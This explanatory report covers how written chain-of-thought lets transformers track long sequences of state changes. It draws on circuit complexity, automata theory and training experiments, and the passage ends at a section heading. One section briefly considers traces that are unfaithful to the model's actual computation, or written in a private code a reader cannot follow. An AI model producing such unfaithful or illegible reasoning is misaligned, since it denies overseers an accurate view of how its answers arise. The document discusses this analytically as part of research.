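# Chain of Thought as Written Memory for Tracking Long Sequences of State Changes

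## Chains of updates, fixed depth and written steps

State tracking means working out the condition of a system after a sequence of changes. A reader does it when a character in a novel leaves a room, and a programmer does it when following a variable through a program. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current large language models, perform a fixed number of sequential operations before they produce each piece of text, but a task can involve any number of changes. Since 2021, researchers have dealt with this mismatch mainly by letting the model write out intermediate results before it answers. They disagree about how much of the improvement comes from the writing and about what the written results are.

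### States, updates and automata

The state of a task is the set of facts that determine what happens next. An update is an event that changes the state. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) defines a state-tracking problem as a text that specifies a sequence of updates, with a question about the state after all of them. Its examples include following pieces on a chessboard, evaluating Python code and tracking who holds which coin after a series of trades.

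The example from here on is a row of five cups, labeled A to E from left to right, so the starting state is ABCDE. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping positions 2 and 3 then gives BCADE, and swapping positions 1 and 2 again gives CBADE. Because the updates name positions rather than cups, someone following along cannot tell which cups the third swap moves without knowing where the first two left them. The order of the updates also matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE, but doing the same two swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

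A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input:

qᵢ = δ(qᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th update, qᵢ is the state after it, and δ (delta) is the rule, which works like a look-up table. Five cups have 120 possible orderings and ten possible swaps of two positions, so the table has 1,200 entries. In the example, q₀ is ABCDE, m₁ is "swap 1 and 2", and the table gives q₁ = BACDE. Neither the table nor the memory grows with the number of updates. A person with a pencil can follow a thousand swaps the same way as three, replacing the old ordering each time.

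### What one forward pass can do

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It generates one token per forward pass, which is one run through its layers. The model first turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Each layer in turn then updates these lists in two steps. The first step is attention, in which each position collects information from itself and earlier positions. The model scores how relevant each of them is and takes a weighted average of the information they hold. In the second step, a small feed-forward network transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the numbers at the final position to compute a probability for each possible next token.

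All positions pass through each layer in parallel. A position in layer 5 can use anything that layer 4 computed at that position or earlier ones, but it cannot use the output of layer 6. The number of layers therefore roughly limits how many operations can be chained so that each uses the result of the previous one. A longer input adds positions, and so more parallel work, but no layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that an input can run to thousands of tokens while the network may have as few as six layers.

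Suppose that a model with 12 layers receives 100 swaps and must immediately give the final order of the cups. If it uses the simplest method, applying one swap per layer, it reaches its last layer with 88 swaps left to apply. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, describe this as a drift in which each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the last, until no layers remain. The state also becomes harder to use as it moves up, because the lower layers can't access it when they process later tokens.

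This rules out only one method. A network can also combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 100 swaps to seven rounds. Much of the case for tracking state without written steps rests on this method, called an associative scan. Some tasks can be done even faster, and complexity theory can partly determine which ones.

### TC0, NC1 and word problems

Complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, and it represents running time because gates at the same level work simultaneously. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1, so they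 are good at counting. NC1 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth grows logarithmically with input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Theorists widely believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it, and every claim below that a task is too hard for constant depth depends on that belief.

A transformer has constant depth and computes in parallel, so it resembles a TC0 circuit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers without writing anything first. These proofs assume that the transformer stores each number with a precision that grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

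We can find out which tracking tasks lie in TC0 by describing them algebraically. A set of updates forms a monoid if combining any two of them gives another update in the set, the grouping of a sequence doesn't affect its result, and one of the updates does nothing. It is a group if every update can also be undone by an update in the set. The word problem is to compute the product m₁·m₂·…·mₙ of a sequence of updates, where each dot means "and then". This describes the same computation as the automaton, because the product of the first i updates determines the state qᵢ.

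The simplest case worth studying is a single bit, such as a light switch that someone may flip or leave alone at each step. The final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even (its parity), so there is no need to compute the intermediate states. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer is enough, with attention summing the flips in parallel and the feed-forward network taking the remainder after division by 2.

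Order matters with both three cups and five, so counting swaps is not enough to locate them. With three cups, a circuit can still find the answer by counting in two stages, because each ordering breaks down into a parity bit and a rotation of the row by zero, one or two places. The circuit first counts the parity at every point in the sequence, then uses it to count the rotations. A group that breaks down into commutative pieces (pieces in which order makes no difference) is called soluble, or "solvable" in most of the papers. Formally, it has a chain of subgroups running from the do-nothing element to the whole group, each normal in the next, with every quotient commutative. The groups for three and four cups are soluble. The group for five cups is not, because taking out parity leaves A5, the group of 60 even orderings, which is not commutative and cannot be broken down further.

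David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem of every finite non-soluble group is NC1-complete, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be converted into it very simply. A constant-depth method for tracking the five cups would therefore give a constant-depth method for every problem in NC1, making the constant-depth class equal to NC1. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) therefore use the reordering of five objects as a model for state tracking in general, since simulating a finite automaton or evaluating a logical formula can be converted into it. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) extends the result to video by proving that following five or more shuffled objects on screen is as hard as the word problem of S5, the group of all 120 orderings of five objects.

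| Group | What it tracks | Number of elements | Does order matter? | Soluble? | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z2 | One bit flipped repeatedly (parity) | 2 | No | Yes | In TC0 |
| Z60 | A dial with 60 positions | 60 | No | Yes | In TC0 |
| A4 × Z5 | Even orderings of four objects, with a five-position dial | 60 | Yes | Yes | In TC0 |
| A5 | Even orderings of five objects | 60 | Yes | No | NC1-complete |
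| S5 | All orderings of five objects | 120 | Yes | No | NC1-complete |

Merrill and colleagues experimented on the three groups with 60 elements so that any difference in difficulty would come from the groups' structure, not their size. Other researchers have since used the same three groups.

These classifications are about handling inputs of every length, so a network may well track five cups correctly through ten or fifty swaps without contradicting the table. Even if a task is in TC0, training may not find a network that solves it.

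### How a written token gets around the stack

To produce a long text, a model runs one forward pass per token. It appends each new token to the text, and the lengthened text is the input to the next pass. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k passes, M is the model and ⊕ means joining the new token on at the end. A result that took the whole stack to compute thus comes back in at the bottom, where every layer of the next pass can use it.

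With the cups, the model reads the list of swaps and writes BACDE. Next, it only has to find BACDE and the second swap, look up one entry of δ and write BCADE. (An ordering may take several tokens, which changes the number of passes but not the principle.) A hundred swaps therefore need a hundred written states, not a hundred layers. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, train small transformers on this format. The input lists the updates m₁ to mₙ, then the states written so far, and the token to predict is the next state.

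A chain of thought, or CoT, is the series of tokens that a model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues. The text of one chain is a trace, and an answer without a chain is a direct answer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that, intuitively, a model's depth limits the number of serial operations it can perform in a direct answer, while writing T tokens raises that limit to T. The theorems that make this precise are part of the case for written states.

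Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, in a room with a whiteboard. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Only the writing on the board carries over between intervals. Real systems keep internal results from earlier passes to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text.

A model may not use a state even after writing it down. Mozer and colleagues asked a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model settled on 42 in its written reasoning, but when the user guessed 42, it answered "lower". This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often such lapses occur.

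### History

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced written steps, which they called scratchpads, and argued that models need them because their number of layers is fixed. They trained models on additions of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while those that wrote out the carrying improved steadily as model size increased. In another experiment, which was a form of state tracking, the model wrote down each line of a Python program as it ran, together with the current values of the variables. On small synthetic programs, this raised accuracy after training from 20% to 41.5%. But on programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, direct prediction reached 10% accuracy, compared with 5% for the scratchpad.

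*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term "chain of thought" and produced such chains without further training. The prompts put a few worked examples before the question, eight for most of the arithmetic tests, and sufficiently large models imitated the format. One task, labelled "state tracking", asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it, which is a parity problem. The largest model tested, PaLM 540B, already answered correctly without a chain of thought when the questions had as many potential flips as the examples. On longer sequences it failed without a chain of thought and did better with one, though accuracy was lower than on the shorter sequences.

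OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) then announced o1, a model that learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that score well. A few months later, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a training method. The reward for its first model, R1-Zero, depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right tags, not on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and the reasoning traces grew longer, but they also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

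### Accurate steps and faithful steps

When the reward does not constrain the content of the steps, it matters what counts as a good step. Researchers use "faithful" both for a step that gives the real order of the cups at that point and for a trace that reflects the computation that actually produced the answer. In this report, the first is called accurate and only the second is called faithful. Levy and colleagues also use "faithful" in the second sense, and they call a trace that merely shows a valid route to the answer "plausible".

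A trace can have either property without the other. Suppose a model works out CBADE internally in one pass and then writes BACDE, BCADE, CBADE because its training data looked like that. Every step is accurate, but the trace is not faithful. Now suppose the model does depend on its written states but mistakenly exchanges positions 3 and 4 at the second swap. It writes BADCE, applies the third swap correctly to that and ends with ABDCE. The trace is inaccurate from the second step on, but it is faithful because it shows how the model reached the wrong answer. A model could also write its states in a private code that it uses in its computation but that is false or meaningless to a reader.

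A trace's accuracy is easier to check than its faithfulness, since anyone can replay the swaps. Checking faithfulness requires intervening on the trace or looking inside the network. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had led one of their models to correct answers on grade-school arithmetic, and found 48 of them logically and mathematically sound. This is evidence of accuracy, but Wei and colleagues left open whether the network's computation followed the same steps.

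### Three views and four disputed questions

The literature contains three views of written steps. The first is that they remove the depth limit by giving a transformer sequential computation it would otherwise lack, and that they are the natural way to get it for tasks like the five cups. The second is that much tracking needs no written steps, because a network can combine updates in parallel. Li, Guo and Andreas found trained models doing this, and found no step-by-step simulation where they looked for it. The third, held by Levy and colleagues, is that written tokens carry the state from pass to pass without explaining the computation, so it is a mistake to read them as an explanation. These views are largely compatible, but they differ on four questions: how many steps a model must write as the sequence of updates grows; what trained models learn, as opposed to what some transformer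 could compute in principle; whether the gain depends on what the steps say, or would survive wrong, outdated or empty ones; and how long a chain of updates models can follow in practice before making an error.

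## The case that written states remove the depth limit

The strongest argument for written states comes from complexity theory. A transformer that answers directly cannot follow some kinds of update sequence, unless a widely held conjecture is false. Writing down each state lets a transformer follow every kind, and the proof describes a network that does this. Merrill and Sabharwal combined these two results in 2023, and Li and colleagues proved their own versions in 2024 under different assumptions about the network's arithmetic.

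### The limit on direct answers

The proofs concern an idealized transformer that must handle inputs of every length n and stores each number in at most c·log n bits, where c is a constant. Merrill and Sabharwal chose this "log precision" because it is just enough to store a position in the text or to average over all positions.

Such a transformer stays within TC0 when it answers directly. In each layer, attention multiplies pairs of numbers, adds up to n of the results at once and divides by a total. Constant-depth threshold circuits can do all of these operations, so a fixed number of layers translates into a circuit of fixed depth. This holds however the weights were obtained, so training cannot remove the limit.

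The word problem for the five cups is NC1-complete, so it lies beyond this limit if TC0 and NC1 differ. In that case, any transformer that answers directly will get the final order wrong for some sequences of swaps. The proof does not give the sequence length at which these errors begin.

### Simulating an automaton one token at a time

A transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it writes roughly one token per update. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this by construction, specifying what each attention head and feed-forward network should compute without training a model.

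The input consists of a start marker at position 0 and the updates m₁ to mₙ at positions 1 to n. The model first writes the starting state q₀, then q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ. It then writes a token for yes or no, because complexity theory studies yes-or-no questions such as "Does the row end as CBADE?" Writing the state qᵢ takes one forward pass, in which the network does four things.

1. It reads the last written state, qᵢ₋₁. This needs no search, since that state is the newest token in the text and enters the network at the current position.
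2. It works out which update comes next. An attention head spreads its weight equally over the start marker and all the states written before the newest one. These are i tokens in total, so the marker receives a weight of 1/i, and the head passes this number on.
3. It fetches that update. The input tokens have computed their own positions in the same way, so the token mⱼ carries the number 1/j. A second head looks for the input token whose number equals 1/i and copies the update mᵢ from it.
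4. It applies the rule. The feed-forward network looks up δ(qᵢ₋₁, mᵢ), and the model writes the result as qᵢ.

For the three swaps from the earlier example, the passes run as follows.

| Newest token in the text | Number from the counting head | Update fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last swap of the input | none needed | none needed | ABCDE |
| ABCDE | 1 | Swap 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| BACDE | 1/2 | Swap 2 and 3 | BCADE |
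| BCADE | 1/3 | Swap 1 and 2 | CBADE |

Each ordering is a single token here, so the vocabulary needs 120 state tokens. The feed-forward network has to store all 1,200 entries of the table for δ, but the number of layers does not depend on the number of swaps.

The construction uses the layers to count tokens and find a matching one, which they do well because both are parallel operations over the whole text. Only the applications of δ have to happen in order, since each takes the result of the previous one, and each pass performs exactly one.

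### How the position lookup stays exact

The third step is difficult because the attention head must match a position. A head scores a token by multiplying each entry of a query vector by the corresponding entry of the token's key vector and adding the products. To match one of 120 states, the network could reserve a coordinate for each state, so that a match scored 1 and everything else 0. This doesn't work for positions, because they have no upper limit and the network has a fixed number of coordinates.

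Multiplying the position numbers themselves doesn't work either. To find the second swap, the model uses the query 1/2, and the keys are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The products are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6, so the head would pick the first swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal's solution, the layer-norm hash, uses a component that transformers already have. Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and rescales the list to a fixed length. They apply it to two numbers and their negatives:

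φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y)

The four entries already have a mean of zero, so only the rescaling has an effect, and φ(x/i, 1/i) is the same vector for every positive i. The hash therefore removes the denominators of the averages that attention produces, which would otherwise differ between places in the text.

The score between the hashes of two numbers q and k is

φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

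This formula gives the cosine of the angle between two arrows from the origin, one to the point (q, 1) and one to (k, 1). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the arrows point the same way, which here requires q = k. Setting the formula equal to 1 and squaring both sides confirms this, since it leaves (q − k)² = 0. In the example, when the model looks for the second swap, the three swaps now score 0.949, 1 and 0.990, so the head picks the second.

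### From automata to general computation

The five cups have only 120 possible states, so one token can hold the entire state. The state of a running computer program can be far larger, and copying all of it each time would make the trace very long. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the model only has to write what changed at each step.

The proof covers Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. A Turing machine has a finite control unit and one or more tapes. At each step, it reads the current cell on each tape, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. The transformer writes one token per step, which records the new control state, the symbols written and the moves. To read a cell later, one attention head adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current position, and another finds the most recent token that records a write to that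 cell. Someone reading a log of variable assignments finds the current value of x in much the same way, by scanning back to the last line that changed it.

This makes the whole text a memory, not just the latest token. It also means that running any computation for t steps requires writing about t tokens.

Earlier researchers had shown that transformers with intermediate steps are as powerful as Turing machines. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), the first such result used numbers of unlimited precision and an encoder–decoder design, in which a separate network reads the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works for the decoder-only design of current language models, without special position encodings.

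### What a given number of written steps buys

Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that some transformer can decide by writing t(n) tokens on inputs of length n. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can decide within a given number of steps or a given amount of tape. Merrill and Sabharwal's main result places the first kind of class between the other two:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

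CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

A transformer that writes t(n) tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in t(n) steps. A Turing machine can in turn simulate the transformer using about t(n) + log n cells of tape. It only has to store the written tokens, since it can recompute everything else whenever it needs the next token. It can also simulate the transformer in about t(n)² + n² steps, because the transformer makes n + t(n) passes and each pass looks back over at most n + t(n) positions.

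The table gives the consequences for different trace lengths. A regular language is a set of texts that some finite automaton can recognize, so "all regular languages" covers every tracking task with a fixed finite set of states.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What some transformer can then do | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Parity and other soluble cases | TC0 |
| About log n | No known problem that a direct answer can't solve | Logarithmic space, or TC0 if numbers are fixed-point |
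| About n | All regular languages, including the five cups | Context-sensitive languages |
| About n² | Finding whether a directed graph has a route between two points | About n⁴ time |
| Any polynomial in n | Every problem in P | P |

A logarithmic trace has about ten tokens for a thousand updates. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with such traces stay within L, the class of problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. Li and colleagues tighten this to TC0 for transformers that use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. They argue that a trace of T binary tokens has only 2ᵀ possible contents, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written at that point. Ten tokens give 1,024 candidates, which is manageable, but 100 tokens give more than 10³⁰. When T grows only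 as fast as log n, the number of candidates grows polynomially, and a constant-depth circuit can simulate the whole process. A logarithmic trace would therefore not be enough to track the five cups at every length, unless TC0 equals NC1.

With a linear number of tokens, the model can simulate every finite automaton and anything else a Turing machine can do in linear time, such as running a machine with counters. It can recognize at most the context-sensitive languages, a large class for which linear memory is enough. It could not recognize even some context-free languages, the kind that describe the nested syntax of programming languages, unless all of them can be parsed in roughly quadratic time, which is faster than any known method.

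Transformers that may write any polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this is the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. They add that running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

It could still be that extra tokens stop helping at some point below this, and Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, rule that out. For any reasonable length r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, they prove that

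CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

so that raising n tokens to n^1.01, for example, makes new problems solvable. The containments above already imply a much coarser gap, between t(n) tokens and t(n)⁹. To sharpen it, Le and colleagues suppose that one small increase adds nothing. By padding inputs with filler symbols, they show that the next small increase would then add nothing either, nor the one after that, until the coarse gap itself would have to close. Since it can't, the supposition is false.

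This separation doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. It has little bearing on the five cups, though, because a linear-length trace is already enough to track them. The padding argument also fails below n, so it can't show whether a trace with fewer tokens than updates would be enough.

### One logic gate per token

Li and colleagues model the limited precision of real networks, which store each number in 16 or 32 bits, however long the text, and round after every operation. The usual proofs of the TC0 limit assume instead that the network computes a long sum exactly and rounds once at the end. With rounding after each addition, the result can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, so the standard argument no longer applies.

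Treating the addition itself as a state-tracking task recovers a limit. The running total is the state, each new number is an update, and rounding is part of the update rule. Adding the same number to two running totals and rounding never reverses their order, so the automaton can't cycle through its states the way a light switch does. For a constant number of bits, automata without such cycles need only AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. Direct answers from constant-precision transformers therefore stay within AC0.

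AC0 is a much tighter limit, and mathematicians have proved that parity lies outside it. A constant-precision transformer that answers directly must therefore fail even at the light switch once the input is long enough. The same is true of the five cups, because you can tell from their final order whether the number of swaps was odd or even. For these transformers, the gap between direct answers and written steps is proven without assuming that TC0 differs from NC1.

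A transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates. In the construction, each token is a single bit, the output of one gate. The position encoding, which tells the network where it is in the text, also stores the circuit's wiring. At each position, it holds the type of the next gate and the index numbers of the two gates or inputs that feed it. In one pass, two attention layers fetch the two bits and a feed-forward network combines them.

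Suppose a circuit has two inputs, numbered 1 and 2. Gate 3 negates input 1, and gate 4 outputs 1 if input 2 and gate 3 are both 1. If input 1 is 0 and input 2 is 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4. For a chain of a thousand gates, the model would have to write a thousand tokens but would still need only two layers. According to Li and colleagues, this works because writing a gate's output back into the input resets its depth to zero.

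Tracking the cups through one swap takes a fixed number of gates, so this construction also needs tokens in proportion to the number of swaps. But it writes the state as a stream of bits for individual gates, and a reader would not recognize BACDE in it. The theorems require written intermediate results, but those results need not be legible.

Li and colleagues also show exactly which problems a transformer can solve with T written tokens, given log precision and a width that may grow polynomially. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with about T + 1 gates, where each gate may be any TC0 computation. A single token can therefore carry the result of a lot of parallel work, but T tokens still chain together only about T such computations.

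### Training with and without written steps

To test the theory, Li and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers from scratch on four tasks, with a separate model for each input length and several depths for each task. The training budget was one million steps, with 64 new examples per step. One task, adding numbers and taking the remainder, has a fast parallel solution, but theorists or cryptographers believe the other three do not.

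The experiments compared three ways of training. In the "base" condition, the model learned only from the final answer. In the "cot" condition, it learned to write the correct intermediate results and read them back. The "hint" condition used the same intermediate results as extra training targets at the input positions, but the model never read them. This condition controls for the possibility that written steps help because they give the model more correct answers to learn from.

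| Task | What the model computes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | The remainder of a sum after division by 2 or 7 | One layer suffices for parity in a direct answer; for division by 7, shallow models with hints do well at moderate lengths and written steps help on long inputs |
| Composing orderings | The result of a sequence of reorderings of five objects | Accuracy mostly about 20% without written steps, no better than guessing one of five numbers; only models that write steps do well |
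| Iterated squaring | A number squared again and again, keeping the remainder after division by a prime | Hard to learn without written steps; one layer is enough with them |
| Circuit value | The output of a logic circuit described in the input | Written steps beat both other conditions |

In iterated squaring, for example, the model might start from 2, work modulo the prime 997, and write 4, 16, 256, 731. Models with written steps outperformed both the base and the hint models on all three serial tasks, especially when the networks had few layers. Without written steps, the models needed many layers or could not solve the tasks at all. The depth argument predicts this pattern, and the hint condition shows that additional training targets alone don't produce it.

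To score the written traces, Li and colleagues supplied the correct trace and counted a success only if the model predicted every token in it. A model that always writes its most probable token would produce the correct trace in exactly those cases, so this method doesn't hide errors that build up along the way.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the theorems. Li and colleagues trained and tested each model at the same length, so the results do not show that a model can handle sequences longer than those it trained on. The comparison also does not cleanly separate what a network can represent from what it learns easily, because written steps break a hard function into many easy ones. The modular addition results suggest that this decomposition helps by itself, since written steps improved accuracy on long inputs even though a shallow network can in principle solve the task without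 them.

### What "any length" assumes

The constructions cover sequences of every length, but a physical network with fixed memory for each number could not run them at every length. A fixed number of bits has only finitely many settings, so two positions in a long enough text must have the same representation unless something in the network grows. Merrill and Sabharwal keep the width constant and let the precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, while Li and colleagues do the reverse. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains that at constant precision no single value can point to an arbitrary position, so the network has to spread the information over many values.

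This growth is slow. A hundred swaps and their written states occupy about 200 positions, which take 8 bits to number, and a million swaps and their states take 21 bits. Numbering positions is therefore not a serious obstacle for a real model, but the layer-norm hash needs more precision. The gap between the correct update's score and its neighbor's shrinks as about 1/(2i⁴) for the i-th update. By the hundredth update the gap is five billionths, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 60 billionths apart, so the two scores would round to the same value in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

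The small gap is also why the construction idealizes attention. Real attention uses softmax, which gives every token some weight and higher-scoring tokens more. Merrill and Sabharwal assume "saturated" attention, which puts all its weight on the highest score however narrow the margin. At the hundredth update, a softmax would have to multiply the scores by nearly a billion to give the right swap a hundred times the weight of its neighbor. The construction also assumes the network can normalize a chosen part of a vector, whereas standard transformers normalize all of it.

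None of these idealizations appears essential to the conclusion. Li and colleagues use ordinary softmax with rounding and write positions in binary code. The score is 0 if every bit of the query and the key agrees, and otherwise so negative that its exponential rounds to zero, so the matching position gets all the weight. For softmax attention more generally, the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists a proof that decoders with logarithmic precision and unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lowers the required precision further. Its attention weights need precision that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time, so squaring the number of steps adds only a constant number of bits.

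Li and colleagues' version has a different weakness. It allows a separate transformer for every input length, with the wiring of the right circuit already stored in its position encodings. With traces of polynomial length, these transformers can solve the problems in P/poly, a class that contains all of P and some problems that no single program can solve. If a single program must generate the weights for every length, the class shrinks to P, which matches Merrill and Sabharwal's result. Li and colleagues defend the looser definition by arguing that developers tend to build larger models for longer inputs.

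The constant-precision limit on direct answers needs no conjecture about TC0 and NC1, but it may apply only to sequences too long to matter in practice. Li and colleagues' models used 16-bit numbers and still learned modular addition without written steps, because the sequences were short enough for 16 bits to act like log precision. Llama 2, a popular language model from Meta, reads up to 4,096 tokens in a 16-bit format that has no number between 256 and 258, so it can't compute an exact average over 257 tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that good performance on natural language may not require exact averages. Merrill and Sabharwal's counting step does require them, so a model of this kind is unlikely to track states by that exact method.

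The largest gap in this argument is that proving a network exists doesn't show that training will find it. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this gap affects only the claim about written steps, because if no transformer can solve a task in a direct answer, no trained one can either. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result that narrows the gap in theory: softmax transformers with a chain of thought remain as powerful as Turing machines even when restricted to solutions that an idealized learning procedure would find. Actual training has no such guarantee, and some design choices can rule out success in advance. A GPT-style model that learns a separate encoding for each position cannot learn the encoding of a position that its training data never reached. If it uses those encodings to find the next swap, it will fail to find the right one there, even if every earlier state is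 written correctly.

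## The case that much tracking needs no written steps

The limit on direct answers concerns inputs of every length, but a real model only has to handle inputs up to some maximum length, so it only needs enough layers for that length. One layer per update would be far too many, but a network that combines updates in pairs needs only a few, and some trained transformers appear to work this way. Some researchers accept that long tracking needs sequential computation, but would rather carry the state inside the network than in text.

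### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose someone makes eight swaps on the row ABCDE: positions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. Following them one at a time, where each step needs the result of the one before it, gives BACDE, BCADE, CBADE, CBDAE, CBDEA, ABDEC, ADBEC and ADEBC.

The associative scan combines the updates first and computes the states at the end. We can write each update as five digits that give, for each position in the new row, the old position of its cup. Swapping positions 1 and 2 is then 21345. To merge two updates, we rearrange the digits of the earlier one in the same way that the later one rearranges the cups. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives 23145, which turns ABCDE into BCADE.

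| Round | Updates that remain |
|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 13245, 21345, 12435, 12354, 52341, 13245, 12435 |
| 1 | 23145, 21435, 42351, 13425 |
| 2 | 32415, 43521 |
| 3 | 14523 |

Applying 14523 to ABCDE gives ADEBC, the same answer as before. The entry 43521 stands for the last four swaps and can be computed without knowing where any cup was after the fourth swap. This works because the updates form a monoid, so grouping them differently doesn't change the result.

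After r rounds, each remaining update covers 2ʳ of the original ones, so a scan of n updates takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. That is 10 rounds for a thousand updates and 20 for a million, and doubling the sequence adds only one round. But the network needs a larger look-up table. The table must hold the result of combining any two of the 120 rearrangements, which takes 14,400 entries, compared with 1,200 for δ.

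A transformer can run the scan so that every position ends up with its own state, not just the last one. Li, Guo and Andreas write the rule as

h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

where h(t, l) is what position t holds after layer l. At the start, each position holds its own update. In layer 1, it fetches the update one place back and combines the two. In layer 2, it fetches a product of two updates from two places back, and in layer 3 a product of four from four places back. After three layers, position 8 holds the product of all eight swaps. Attention does the fetching and the feed-forward network does the combining.

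### Shortcuts to automata

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length n. This definition alone would allow some useless solutions. With ten possible swaps, a shallow network could memorize the answers to all 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of length 100, or each of ten layers could look up the combined effect of ten swaps in a list of 10¹⁰ entries. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts of modest width. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to log n and a feed-forward width that grows as the square of the number of states.

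For soluble automata, the number of layers needed depends on the number of states, not on the length of the sequence. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks any finite automaton into simple groups and memory units, arranged so that each part feeds the next. A memory unit holds the last value written to it, and an attention head can implement one by attending to the most recent write. In a soluble automaton, the simple groups are all commutative, so they are counters that wrap around, like the parity bit and the rotation that locate three cups.

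Most small groups are soluble, which puts them among the easy cases. According to Liu and colleagues, A5 is the only non-soluble group with fewer than 120 elements. However, an automaton can be hard even with few states. The smallest non-soluble one has five, and tracking it is like following one cup among five while someone shuffles the whole row.

Liu and colleagues tested whether training produces shortcuts by training GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The networks read 100 random updates and had to give the state after each one, all in a single pass. For every automaton, including those for A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. The networks saw at most a million sequences, far too few for them to succeed by memorizing. Automata whose updates don't commute needed deeper networks, in line with the theory. By contrast,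 the models Li and colleagues trained for their 2024 paper mostly failed to compose orderings of five objects without written steps. Training was unstable in Liu and colleagues' experiments too, so the best of 20 runs shows only that training can produce a shortcut, not that it usually does.

The shortcuts were also brittle. Networks that had learned parity from sequences with about 50% flips did worse when that proportion changed. They made more errors when the total number of flips had been rare in training, which suggests that they counted the flips and then looked up whether the count was odd. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. On S5, the networks could fail to learn at all if the training data left out many of the intermediate states.

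An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state at every token, had none of these problems. A transformer also kept perfect accuracy in the parity tests with unusual flip counts and longer sequences when Liu and colleagues trained it to write out each state and biased its attention toward recent tokens. Shortcuts save sequential work, but in these experiments they were less reliable than writing out the state.

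### How many layers a given length requires

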